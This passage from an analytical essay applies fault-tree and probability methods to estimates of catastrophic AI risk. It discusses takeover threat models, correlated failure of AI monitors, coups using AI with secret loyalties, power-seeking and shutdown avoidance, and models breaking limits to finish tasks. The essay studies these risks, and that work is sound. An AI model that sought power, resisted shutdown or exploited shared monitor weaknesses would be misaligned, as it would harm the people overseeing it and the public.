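The manual illustrates the gap with two cut sets that share an event with a probability of 20%. The first set also contains events with probabilities of 50% and 70%, and the second also contains a different event with a probability of 20%. The bound is 10.7%, while the exact answer, found by conditioning on the shared event, is 9.6%: 0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.2)] = 9.6%.

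PTC, which makes engineering software, describes a motor in *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods* that can overheat through three cut sets, two of which share an event. The sum of the cut sets' probabilities is 21%, the Esary-Proschan bound is 19.6% and the exact answer is just under 18.6%, so the three figures rank in the same order as in the AI example. PTC's *Esary Proschan* gives a refined version of the bound, which takes out any events that belong to every cut set and multiplies by their probabilities only once. For the three AI routes, this gives exactly 32.9%. It wouldn't help with the motor, because no event belongs to all three sets.

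Nuclear engineers can usually ignore the difference. In *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial for risk analysts, Weglian (2026) says that the double counting is very small when failure probabilities are below one in a thousand, but can be significant when events with probabilities above 10% appear in many cut sets. Estimates of AI catastrophe often include probabilities far above 10%, and A has a probability of 50% and appears in every set. Ignoring the double counting can therefore cause large errors here.

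The bound also has a condition that AI routes may not meet. Platz (1982), in *Bounds for the Probability of a Union*, explains that it holds for events that are "associated", a form of positive dependence. Cut sets meet this condition if they consist of independent failures joined only by AND and OR gates. But suppose that only one of the three AI routes could ever happen: a takeover by AI systems, a takeover by a small group, or a gradual loss of control. The total risk would then be the sum of their probabilities, 45%, which is above the bound of 38.6%.

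An estimator who doesn't know how the sets depend on one another can only give a range for the total risk. If three sets each have a probability of 15%, the total could be anywhere from 15%, if they always occur together, to 45%, if no two ever do. George Boole derived these limits in the nineteenth century, and Maurice Fréchet later showed that narrowing them requires more information.

Knowing how often both sets in each pair are complete allows much closer limits. Subtracting the probabilities of all three pairs from the sum gives a lower limit of 45% − 13.5% = 31.5%. For an upper limit, the estimator subtracts only enough pairs to link all the sets without forming a loop. Linking three sets takes two pairs, so the limit is 45% − 9% = 36%. Platz surveys limits of this kind and tests them on a fault tree with ten cut sets. The exact probability was 5.80%, the best upper limit based on pairs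 was 6.05%, and the Esary-Proschan bound was 6.14%. Limits based on pairs are also useful for AI because they hold for any kind of dependence, including rivalry. The estimator still has to judge the pairs, but people can at least think about the question "how likely is it that both of these would happen?"

Engineers also calculate how much each component matters. The Fussell-Vesely measure, which Weglian recommends for finding useful improvements, is

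(current risk − risk if the component never fails) / current risk

For the three AI routes, this measure is 100% for A and 22% for each of the three developments. Weglian also describes it as the fraction of the risk that includes a particular failure. The two descriptions give nearly the same number when failures are rare, but different numbers here. AI systems would complete their route in 46% of the futures that end in catastrophe, but preventing that would remove 22% of the risk.

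The number of sets a component belongs to can be a poor guide to its importance. Weglian gives an example with five cut sets and a total risk of 1.01%. One failure can cause the accident on its own, and preventing it cuts the risk to about 0.01%. Another failure belongs to three of the five sets, but preventing it leaves the risk at 1.01% because those three sets are very unlikely. In the AI example, A was decisive because it belonged to every set.

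### Common-cause failure

All these bounds are valid only if the probability of each cut set is right. If the estimator has missed dependence between the failures in a set, even the upper bound can fall below the true risk. Engineers worry about this especially with backup systems. A plant with two pumps loses its cooling only if both fail, so the two failures belong to the same set.

When one cause disables several such components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The NRC lists the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and the 1985 loss of feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant as events that involved such failures.

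*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts allow for common-cause failures. They count failure events in a group of similar components and calculate the share in which a given number failed together. For one type of failure in a pair of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of events disable both. Suppose each pump has a one in a thousand chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in a million. With the 1.1% included, both fail about 22 times in a million.

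The share depends on the cause. For the same pumps, it was about 3.5% when something in the environment, such as fire or debris, caused the failure. Someone who knows why one pump failed can therefore make a better estimate for the other.

AI safeguards may share weaknesses. A company might use one AI system to monitor another and a third to check the monitor, but if all three come from the same training process, the same flaw could cause all three to fail. If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, treating them as independent gives a 1% chance that both fail. But if the second fails in half the cases where the first does, the chance is 5%. A chain estimate that treated these two safeguards as independent would then be five times too low.

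The NRC can estimate such shares because it has records. Ma and colleagues report 164 common-cause events at US plants in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and warn that the estimates will become harder to make. Estimates of how often AI safeguards would fail together, in circumstances that have never occurred, have to rely on judgment.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) apply fault trees to artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their top event, an AI improves itself repeatedly until it can dominate the world, and then causes a global catastrophe.

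Six conditions must all hold: superintelligence of this kind is possible, people create a "seed AI" that can improve itself, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

The six conditions form a chain like Carlsmith's, but some of them branch into alternatives. The tree has seven ways to create a seed AI, including human-level general AI, a system that is good only at AI research, and a complete emulation of a human brain. Emulation has its own short chain, in which people must scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation. An estimate based on only one kind of seed AI would miss the other six.

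Three other conditions have no alternatives, so every cut set includes them: superintelligence is possible, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Together they limit the total risk in the same way as A. If each independently had an 80% chance of being met, the risk could not exceed about 51%, no matter how many kinds of seed AI people might build.

Barrett and Baum also acknowledged that they didn't know which gates to use. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during self-improvement, and anything else. The gate is an AND if any one measure is enough to make the goals safe, because all four must then fail, and an OR if safety requires all four, because one failure is then enough. They drew this as an "AND/OR?" gate and suggested giving each version a probability.

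This uncertainty can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the AND gate gives about 6% and the OR gate about 94%. For the three AI routes, the worst shortcut was off by only 12 percentage points. If people can't agree on whether one good safety measure would be enough, debates about whether someone's estimates are slightly too cautious seem to matter little.

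A restatement can also change an OR gate to an AND gate by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. With a 50% chance for each failure, the OR version gives 75% and the AND version 25%. The AND version is more plausible, since a contained superintelligence hasn't gained control of anything.

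The model also includes interventions, many of which act on several parts of the tree. Boards that review risky research could stop any kind of seed AI project, and could also insist on containment. Encouraging safety research affects thirty points where attempts to make an AI's goals safe might fail. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow to each, because an intervention may work better at some points than at others.

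An estimator who doesn't know whether effective review boards will exist is in the same position as the one who doesn't know which of two worlds they live in. Seed AI and uncontained superintelligence are both more likely without the boards. Catastrophe needs both, so this dependence makes the risk higher than it would be if they were independent and had the same individual probabilities. Every kind of seed AI project is also more likely without the boards, but because any one of them is enough to produce seed AI, the dependence among projects lowers the risk by the same comparison.

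Barrett and Baum left the numbers to future work. Their tree also covers only AI that takes control after improving itself, so it would include just one of the three routes in the example with A.

### MTAIR and newer models

A larger project, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), tried to cover more of the debate by mapping the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk and the connections between them. The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It includes how people might develop very capable AI, how quickly that AI might improve, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control. The project's software can also take probability estimates.

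The MTAIR team separates catastrophes in which one AI project or coalition gains decisive power over the world from those in which people lose control without anyone gaining it. By definition these can't both happen, so an estimator can add their probabilities. Most routes to each kind of catastrophe involve misaligned AI, but some don't. A project's leaders might use aligned AI to cause a catastrophe, or groups with aligned AI might destroy what people value by competing with one another. Solving alignment would remove much of the risk in this model, but not all of it.

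The arrows in the MTAIR map mean that learning about one thing should change your estimate of another. They don't always mean that one causes the other, so you can't always use them to predict what a policy would do. For example, visible accidents may be good evidence that AI systems are misaligned, but hiding the accidents wouldn't align the systems.

Turning a written argument into a model like this takes a lot of work. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) uses language models to extract an argument's structure and then add its probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Meyer tested this on Carlsmith's argument and says it reduced weeks of work to minutes, though the extraction is still imperfect. Even a perfect extraction would contain only the routes that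 Carlsmith wrote about, so it could reveal hidden dependence among his premises but not supply the missing sets of causes.

Researchers disagree about which kind of model to use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an approach that identifies as many credible accident scenarios as possible, maps them with fault trees and similar diagrams, and gives each step a probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for Bayesian networks instead, on the grounds that they can represent a range of plausible values for each variable, which avoids false precision, and don't need a history of past catastrophes.

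Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add that Bayesian networks can represent dependence that simpler models leave out. But these networks require many judgments. Carlsmith's chain needs six probabilities, while a full account of how six yes-or-no events depend on one another needs 63. A network with few connections needs fewer than 63, but someone has to decide which connections to leave out, and experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated numbers even for the connections that remain.

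Jackson and colleagues also report that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, and that traditional engineering methods fit AI poorly because they assume people can identify in advance how a system might fail. Every formula here assigns zero probability to a route that nobody has listed, so the total will be too low even if the estimator handles the overlaps perfectly. Barrett and Baum guard against this with catch-all branches such as "other seed AI", but anyone estimating the probability of those branches faces the same difficulty as the mechanics who had to estimate "all other problems" for a car that wouldn't start.

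## Routes to AI catastrophe that a single chain leaves out

Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his six premises were false. He mentions accidental deployments, projects driven by curiosity, and systems that seek power without meeting his definition of powerful planning systems. He would add a percentage point or two for all such cases, but he calls that figure "especially unprincipled".

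All these exceptions involve AI systems seeking power that nobody meant them to have. The addition leaves out misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power, and AI that empowers the wrong people. Any estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe has to include such routes separately.

### Many harms and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual scenario "decisive" because one extremely capable system abruptly causes the catastrophe. In her "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions from many AI systems gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

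Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers can get into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

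The causes here are a fragile society and a trigger. A healthy society could recover from the blackouts, and a fragile one might last for decades without a trigger. Epidemiologists call this causal interaction because each cause needs the other to produce the collapse. These causes include none of Carlsmith's premises about misaligned power-seeking, and they may not require AI as capable as the systems in his first premise.

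A single chain is a particularly poor way to estimate this kind of risk, because many combinations of harms might weaken society enough. Kasirzadeh sorts the harms in her scenario into five groups: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Suppose that any three of these would make society fragile, and that each has an independent 30% chance of becoming severe. A chain that requires three particular harms has a probability of 0.3³ = 2.7%. But there are ten ways to choose three harms out of five, and the chance that at least three become severe is 16.3%. That chance could be higher if the harms are correlated. For example, if each harm has a 50% chance in half of possible worlds and a 10% chance in the other half, independently of the others within each half, each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of three or more is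 about 25%. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, one would then multiply by the chance of a trigger in such a society.

These numbers are only illustrations. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities and leaves the probabilistic side of the question to other work. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. If they could, the collapse would be a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe. An estimator should therefore treat permanence as another component of the set.

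Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a similar process and explains in more detail how harms worsen one another. Bales argues that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens governments. Repeated attacks can use up staff and money, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so they have less reason to address them. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

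Bales uses "interaction" to mean that the harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. This condition is weaker than the epidemiologists', because two harms could be far worse together even if one of them alone would have been enough for a catastrophe. Bales focuses on cases where interactions make catastrophe much worse or more likely, but he deliberately includes cases where it would have happened without them.

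He describes three ways such a crisis could lead to an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme power and keep it. People might hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody controls the outcome. Or a society already in crisis might be easier for AI systems to take over.

The first two pathways are additions to Carlsmith's chain, but the third ends in the takeover he has already estimated. It belongs in his fifth premise, the probability that power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. Suppose a third of the futures that reach this premise contain a polycrisis, and disempowerment has a 60% chance in those futures and a 30% chance in the others. The weighted average is 40%, which is Carlsmith's figure. An estimator who wrote 30% because they imagined a healthy society should raise their number to 40%, but one who already considered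 weakened societies should keep theirs. Neither should add "takeover during a polycrisis" to the total as a separate route.

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study, and compares this to NASA planning for failures that it doesn't expect. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents don't have limitless ambitions. He concentrates on what could go wrong, but says in a footnote that harms can also reduce one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. His account gives a reason to include the route, but it doesn't show that harms from AI would make each other worse on average.

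### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe as people lose influence over the economy, the state and other systems that shape their lives. Their scenario requires neither a hostile AI nor a single transformative advance. Their claim, too, is that this outcome is plausible given current trends and incentives.

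Bales describes one way catastrophe could happen. As AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more tasks, organisations that refuse to use it lose out to those that do. Eventually AI makes most of the decisions that matter. Much of it serves the narrow interests of whoever deployed it, or pursues measurable targets such as GDP at the expense of human wellbeing. People may see that things are going badly and still be unable to change course, because any group that gives up AI on its own will fall behind and because elites may be happy with the results.

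This set contains capable AI, competitive pressure to use it, and a failure to coordinate. The first two resemble Carlsmith's first two premises, though the AI systems don't have to plan or understand how power would help them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Anything that halted progress would therefore block these routes as well as a takeover.

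*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a narrower version, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to survive. Mass unemployment alone wouldn't cause this, since governments could tax the owners of AI and share the money. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by an author who works at OpenAI and Harvard, argues that a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy because voters would force the government to act. But it also warns that AI could weaken democracy. If so, economic and political losses interact. Unemployed people can still vote for help, and workers without political rights can strike, but people who have lost both their jobs and their rights may have no way to recover either.

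This route partly overlaps with Carlsmith's chain. He allows for misaligned systems that gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, and he considers the effect of all such systems together. If the systems that slowly take over the economy are also seeking power in unintended ways, and do enough damage along the way, his 5% already includes that future. He leaves out futures where AI systems do what people ask of them and people lose control anyway.

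### People who use AI to seize power

AI systems could also contribute to a catastrophe by doing exactly what a few people tell them to do. Forethought's research summary *AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It lists three risk factors: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A coup could happen even in an established democracy.

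Human plotters have usually needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a government that uses AI systems as tax agents and orders them to target its opponents. The AI systems wouldn't leak the order, blow the whistle or resign, as human officials might.

A coup of this kind requires very capable AI, people willing to seize power, control over the AI, and the failure of courts, legislatures and armies to stop them. For the coup to be an existential catastrophe, the resulting regime must also last. The first requirement is close to Carlsmith's first premise, which is about AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power. The coup doesn't require his premises about misalignment. Solving alignment might even help the plotters, because they need AI that obeys them. Forethought calls the threat serious, which is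 a stronger claim than calling it plausible but still not a probability.

A coup is mostly a separate path, since it can succeed without any of the harms that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe. It isn't independent of an AI takeover, though. An anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report complained that it neglected the correlation between catastrophes from human misuse and those from misaligned AI. One commenter on Forethought's research suggested a possible link. Plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to monitor them, which would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to keep the power for themselves. On this account, an attempted coup is part of both routes. But the same commenter noted that if the systems did hand power to the plotters, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

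### Adding a route without double counting

Because these routes overlap, adding their separate probabilities to that of the original chain would count some catastrophes more than once. An estimator can avoid this by counting the second route only when the first chain is not completed, and the third only when neither of the first two is completed. These cases can't happen together, so their probabilities can be added. For the three routes that share component A, the sum is 15% + 10.5% + 7.35%, or about 32.9%, which matches the full formula. The order in which the routes are counted changes how much each appears to contribute, but not the total.

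This also makes the question easier to think about, because the estimator can look at where the first chain would break. Carlsmith's numbers imply the following.

| First premise to fail | Share of futures | Routes that might remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems aren't feasible by 2070 | 35.0% | Collapse after many harms from weaker AI |
| There are no strong incentives to build them | 13.0% | The same, or loss of influence to more specialised AI |
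| Safe systems aren't much harder to build | 31.2% | Coups with obedient AI, gradual disempowerment |
| Deployed systems don't seek power on a large scale | 7.3% | The same |
| People contain the power-seeking | 8.1% | Collapse of a society weakened by the damage, emergency rule that never ends |
| Disempowerment isn't a catastrophe | 0.3% | Unclear |

If other AI catastrophes had a 1% chance in the first row and a 5% chance in each of the next four, they would add about 3.3 percentage points and bring the total to 8.5%. These chances are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the tiny last row. Nearly half of the increase would come from futures with powerful AI, strong incentives to use it, and no special difficulty in making it safe. These futures have everything that a coup or gradual disempowerment requires, even though someone who worries only about takeover would regard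 them as the good ones.

The 2070 deadline matters more for slow routes than for fast ones. If people have lost most of their influence by 2070 but could still get it back, the catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so an estimate with that deadline doesn't count it, even if it becomes inevitable in 2075.

### How much a takeover chain misses

AronT, who blames low estimates mainly on poor conditioning, thinks the omitted routes matter less than critics suppose. An estimator should in theory consider every combination of true and false premises, but AronT argues that most of the probability of catastrophe lies in futures where all the premises hold, because a catastrophe would usually imply them. For example, if AI has taken over the world, somebody must have been able to build very capable AI and had some reason to. AronT makes an exception for the premise about alignment, because a large network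 of AI systems could behave dangerously even if each system was aligned.

I find no fault with this as an argument about takeovers, which AronT was discussing, but it doesn't apply to coups or social collapse, because neither implies that alignment was hard or that AI systems sought power.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave probabilities for the six premises that multiply to 30%, and put the risk of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at roughly 35–40%. The other routes therefore add 5 to 10 points, and the chain accounts for 75–86% of his total. Carlsmith's 5% and the one or two points he adds to it imply a similar share, 71–83%, although his addition covers only power-seeking.

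Other routes to AI catastrophe can make up most of a low risk estimate even if they barely change a high one. Lifland's step for these routes looks modest partly because the probability from his chain is already high, at 30%. Other AI catastrophes happen in 7–14% of the remaining futures. If they were equally common in the 95% of futures left over from Carlsmith's chain, they would add about 7 to 14 points and more than double his total. Carlsmith may well think they are less common than that.

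*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by an optimist, guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of factors that would not be catastrophic individually. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, the US government restricts new models to AI labs and national security uses. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The essay compares this to the First World War, which had many structural causes and one immediate trigger.

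If more than half of AI catastrophes were like this, a takeover chain would miss more than half of the risk. But the essay is about the transition going very badly for the United States or humanity, and many such outcomes would fall short of an existential catastrophe. The "hot mess" is also a catch-all category, so it is more likely to be the largest. It looks large partly because the author considers takeover unlikely. The author argues that when today's models misbehave, they usually do their assigned task in the wrong way and don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal.

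### If AI systems don't seek power

Thorstad challenges the takeover chain more directly. Its third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The chain needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many AI systems would probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

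Thorstad argues that ordinary misalignment doesn't establish this. An AI system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Many known cases of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

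That refusal is weak evidence, because it shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but not how the model would behave halfway through a long task. Even *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, which reports little sign of scheming in current models, says they can be so eager to complete a task that they violate common-sense limits.

Thorstad is more persuasive about the mathematical arguments. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, an agent with most possible goals does better by keeping its options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down. If you randomly shuffle the values it gives to these states, shutdown has the highest value only a quarter of the time.

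Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are three other states, the same reasoning implies that the agent will prefer Dreamland 80% of the time. So either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He also objects that training doesn't shuffle values at random, and that an agent could resist being shut down without wanting to disempower humanity.

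At most, this shows that the leading arguments for power-seeking fail, and AI systems might seek power anyway. But an estimator who had relied on those arguments should lower the probability of every set that contains AI power-seeking, including the takeover that Bales thinks a polycrisis would make easier. The other sets are unaffected, because social collapse, gradual disempowerment and coups don't require AI that seeks power. A coup does require people who seek it, and Thorstad remarks that very few humans seek global power, but a few would be enough to attempt one.

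If his argument persuades someone to cut Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 20%, the chain's estimate falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. With the illustrative rates from the table, the risk from the other routes rises slightly, from 3.3% to 3.5%, because some of the futures that would have ended in takeover are now exposed to those routes instead. The total falls from 8.5% to 6.0%, and the other routes' share of it rises from about 40% to nearly 60%.

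## Estimates that list what must go right

An estimator can also list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Any one failure is then enough for catastrophe, and multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of survival instead of the chance of doom. Soares proposed this approach when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

### Soares's reversal

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares considers someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step. If they give each of n steps about 50%, the overall probability is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the argument's format.

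Carlsmith had included a positively worded version that listed ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, but Soares thought this didn't address his worry. Any one of those ways would be enough, so someone who gives 50% to each of six gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, which is the same calculation in different words. A better test is to list conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. In Soares's example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and AI researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%, though Soares says these aren't his own numbers. The same person could easily accept a 5% risk after reading Carlsmith's list and a 77.5% risk after reading this one.

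Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose that meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, but people still have a 40% chance of surviving if at least one fails. The chance of survival is then 22.5% + 77.5% × 40% = 53.5%, and the risk falls from 77.5% to 46.5%.

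Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) later gave a fuller list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He argued that survival was the narrow target, in reply to people who saw catastrophe as the narrow target and kept asking how he could be so confident that humanity would hit it. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%.

His requirements fall into three groups. First, the state of the world has to allow a good outcome, which means that there is some way to use early AGI to prevent disaster, a leading organisation knows and accepts it, and that organisation has enough time to carry it out without governments getting in the way. Second, researchers have to solve alignment, which means noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it and doing much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the organisations that first build AGI have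 to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, recognise warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking.

One commenter objected that the list leaves out the premise that an early rogue AGI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended this premise by arguing that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and should be easy to surpass. He pointed out that only about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional Go player and the last time a professional beat the best AI. But an AI can practise Go against itself millions of times, which it can't do with taking over the world. An estimator should give this premise its own probability. If there is a 92% chance that at least one requirement fails, and a failure leads to ruin 70% of the time, the risk is about 65%.

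### When one factor drives every requirement

A list of requirements for survival has the opposite bias to a list of steps towards catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of meeting each of five requirements. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 7.8%, so the risk of catastrophe is 92%.

But one hidden factor, such as humanity's competence, may affect all five. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement if it is competent and a 30% chance if it isn't. The earlier example with two possible worlds used the same numbers, so the chance of meeting all five is again 29.6%, and the risk is about 70%. Ignoring the dependence makes the risk look too high here, whereas it made the risk look too low when the five steps led to catastrophe.

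Avoiding extreme numbers also has the opposite effect here, because it raises the estimated risk. An estimator who gives each of five requirements an 85% chance of being met, when the right figure is 95%, gets a risk of 56% instead of 23%.

Soares expects readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He concedes that his requirements are correlated, because solving one problem is evidence of the ability to solve others, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He adds that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. That is true only if a competent humanity would solve practically all of them. In the example, a competent humanity has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, so going from five requirements to twenty cuts the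 chance of survival from 29.6% to about 6%.

His main reply is that the shared factor, humanity's competence, looks low. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he writes, the US government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. He expects the world to handle AI no better. If the probability that humanity is competent is 10% instead of 50%, the chance of meeting all five requirements is about 6%, and the risk is about 94%.

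Soares can therefore accept the correlation and still put the risk above 90%. But his estimate then depends mostly on a single judgment about competence, and the length of his list adds little support. The evidence for that judgment is mixed, since scientists developed effective vaccines in under a year during the same pandemic. Carlsmith noted in his replies to Soares's earlier review that some kinds of incompetence could help. People are often suspicious of strange new technology, and small accidents can provoke a very strong backlash, as they did with nuclear power. A society that overreacts might be bad at alignment research but good at stopping AI development, so the same factor could make one requirement less likely to be met and another more likely.

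Carlsmith also suggested handling shared factors in general by making them premises. If Trump's chances in 2016 depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should directly estimate the probability that he was, and then allow for the chance that he would win even if he wasn't. The calculation with competent and incompetent worlds does the same thing.

### Many developers, many chances

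Lifland, the forecaster who put the risk from Carlsmith's six premises at 30%, had a different reason to start from success. In a strategy board game, players often aim for a position that makes a win very likely, even if the game is far from over. He thinks people should look for similar positions with AI. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, use safe AI systems to watch for dangerous ones, and spend the extra time on alignment research.

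Lifland argues that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system, or group of systems, will disempower humanity. But people are safe only once they reach a state where nobody will deploy such a system. If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Some of Carlsmith's premises might therefore deserve very high probabilities, which readers hesitate to give because they sound overconfident.

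Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but thought estimating the chance of a near-perfect future was too broad a task. It would require probabilities for misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes without an obvious catastrophe, and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that an estimator could ask only which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe, not whether they are ideal. That seems a fair reply, and it preserves Lifland's point about the number of developers.

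A post on LessWrong combines this point with a chain. It treats the risk from any one AGI project as a chain of four steps:

| Step for the first AGI project | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| The AGI pursues goals in a way that would give it reasons to take over if misaligned | 35% |
| People fail to align it | 25% |
| It gets access to real-world resources | 75% |
| It is powerful enough to cause doom | 80% |

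These multiply to 5.25%. Even with much more pessimistic numbers (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%), the first project would cause doom only about 45% of the time. But people will build many AGIs, and every one of them has to be safe, so the post's overall risk estimate is about 25%.

The 25% total is roughly the risk from five or six independent projects at 5.25% each. Twenty would give 66%. The writer expects a very large number of AGIs but gives a lower total because their outcomes are highly correlated and because people should get better at alignment and monitoring with practice. This seems a sensible way to combine the two forms, but the 25% still depends on guesses about how quickly the risk per project falls and how strongly the projects are correlated, neither of which can be worked out from the 5.25%.

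### The fallacy in reverse

An EA Forum post describes a mistake it calls the "reverse multiple-stage fallacy," which makes an event look too likely. Someone splits the event into many mutually exclusive ways it could happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and adds them up. If catastrophe could happen in ten such ways, each with a 1% probability, an estimator who never assigns less than 5% would get a total of 50% instead of 10%.

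The post's author rarely sees anyone do this with explicit numbers. More often, people call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. A disjunctive argument isn't fallacious in itself, since the total is too high only if some of the parts are too high.

Soares's list is open to this criticism because some of his requirements may be nearly certain to be met. The writer who estimated 5.25% thinks there is a better than 95% chance that some workable way to use AGI to prevent disaster exists, if humanity meets the other requirements. The same writer thinks another requirement, having alignment researchers whose work is part of AGI development, has basically been met already. If ten requirements each had a 99% chance of being met, the chance of failure would be only about 10%. So a long list is not much evidence of danger until someone shows that its items are doubtful.

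A similar challenge to arguments for doom appears in a fictional dialogue on LessWrong. A pessimist says that two dozen things may change when AI systems go from weaker than humans to stronger. The pessimist adds that even if people anticipate three quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and a single failure could be fatal. A more hopeful character asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If the true chance of getting through all 24 changes is 90%, someone who treats them as independent and gives each a 95% chance of going well will estimate only 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each change about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident.

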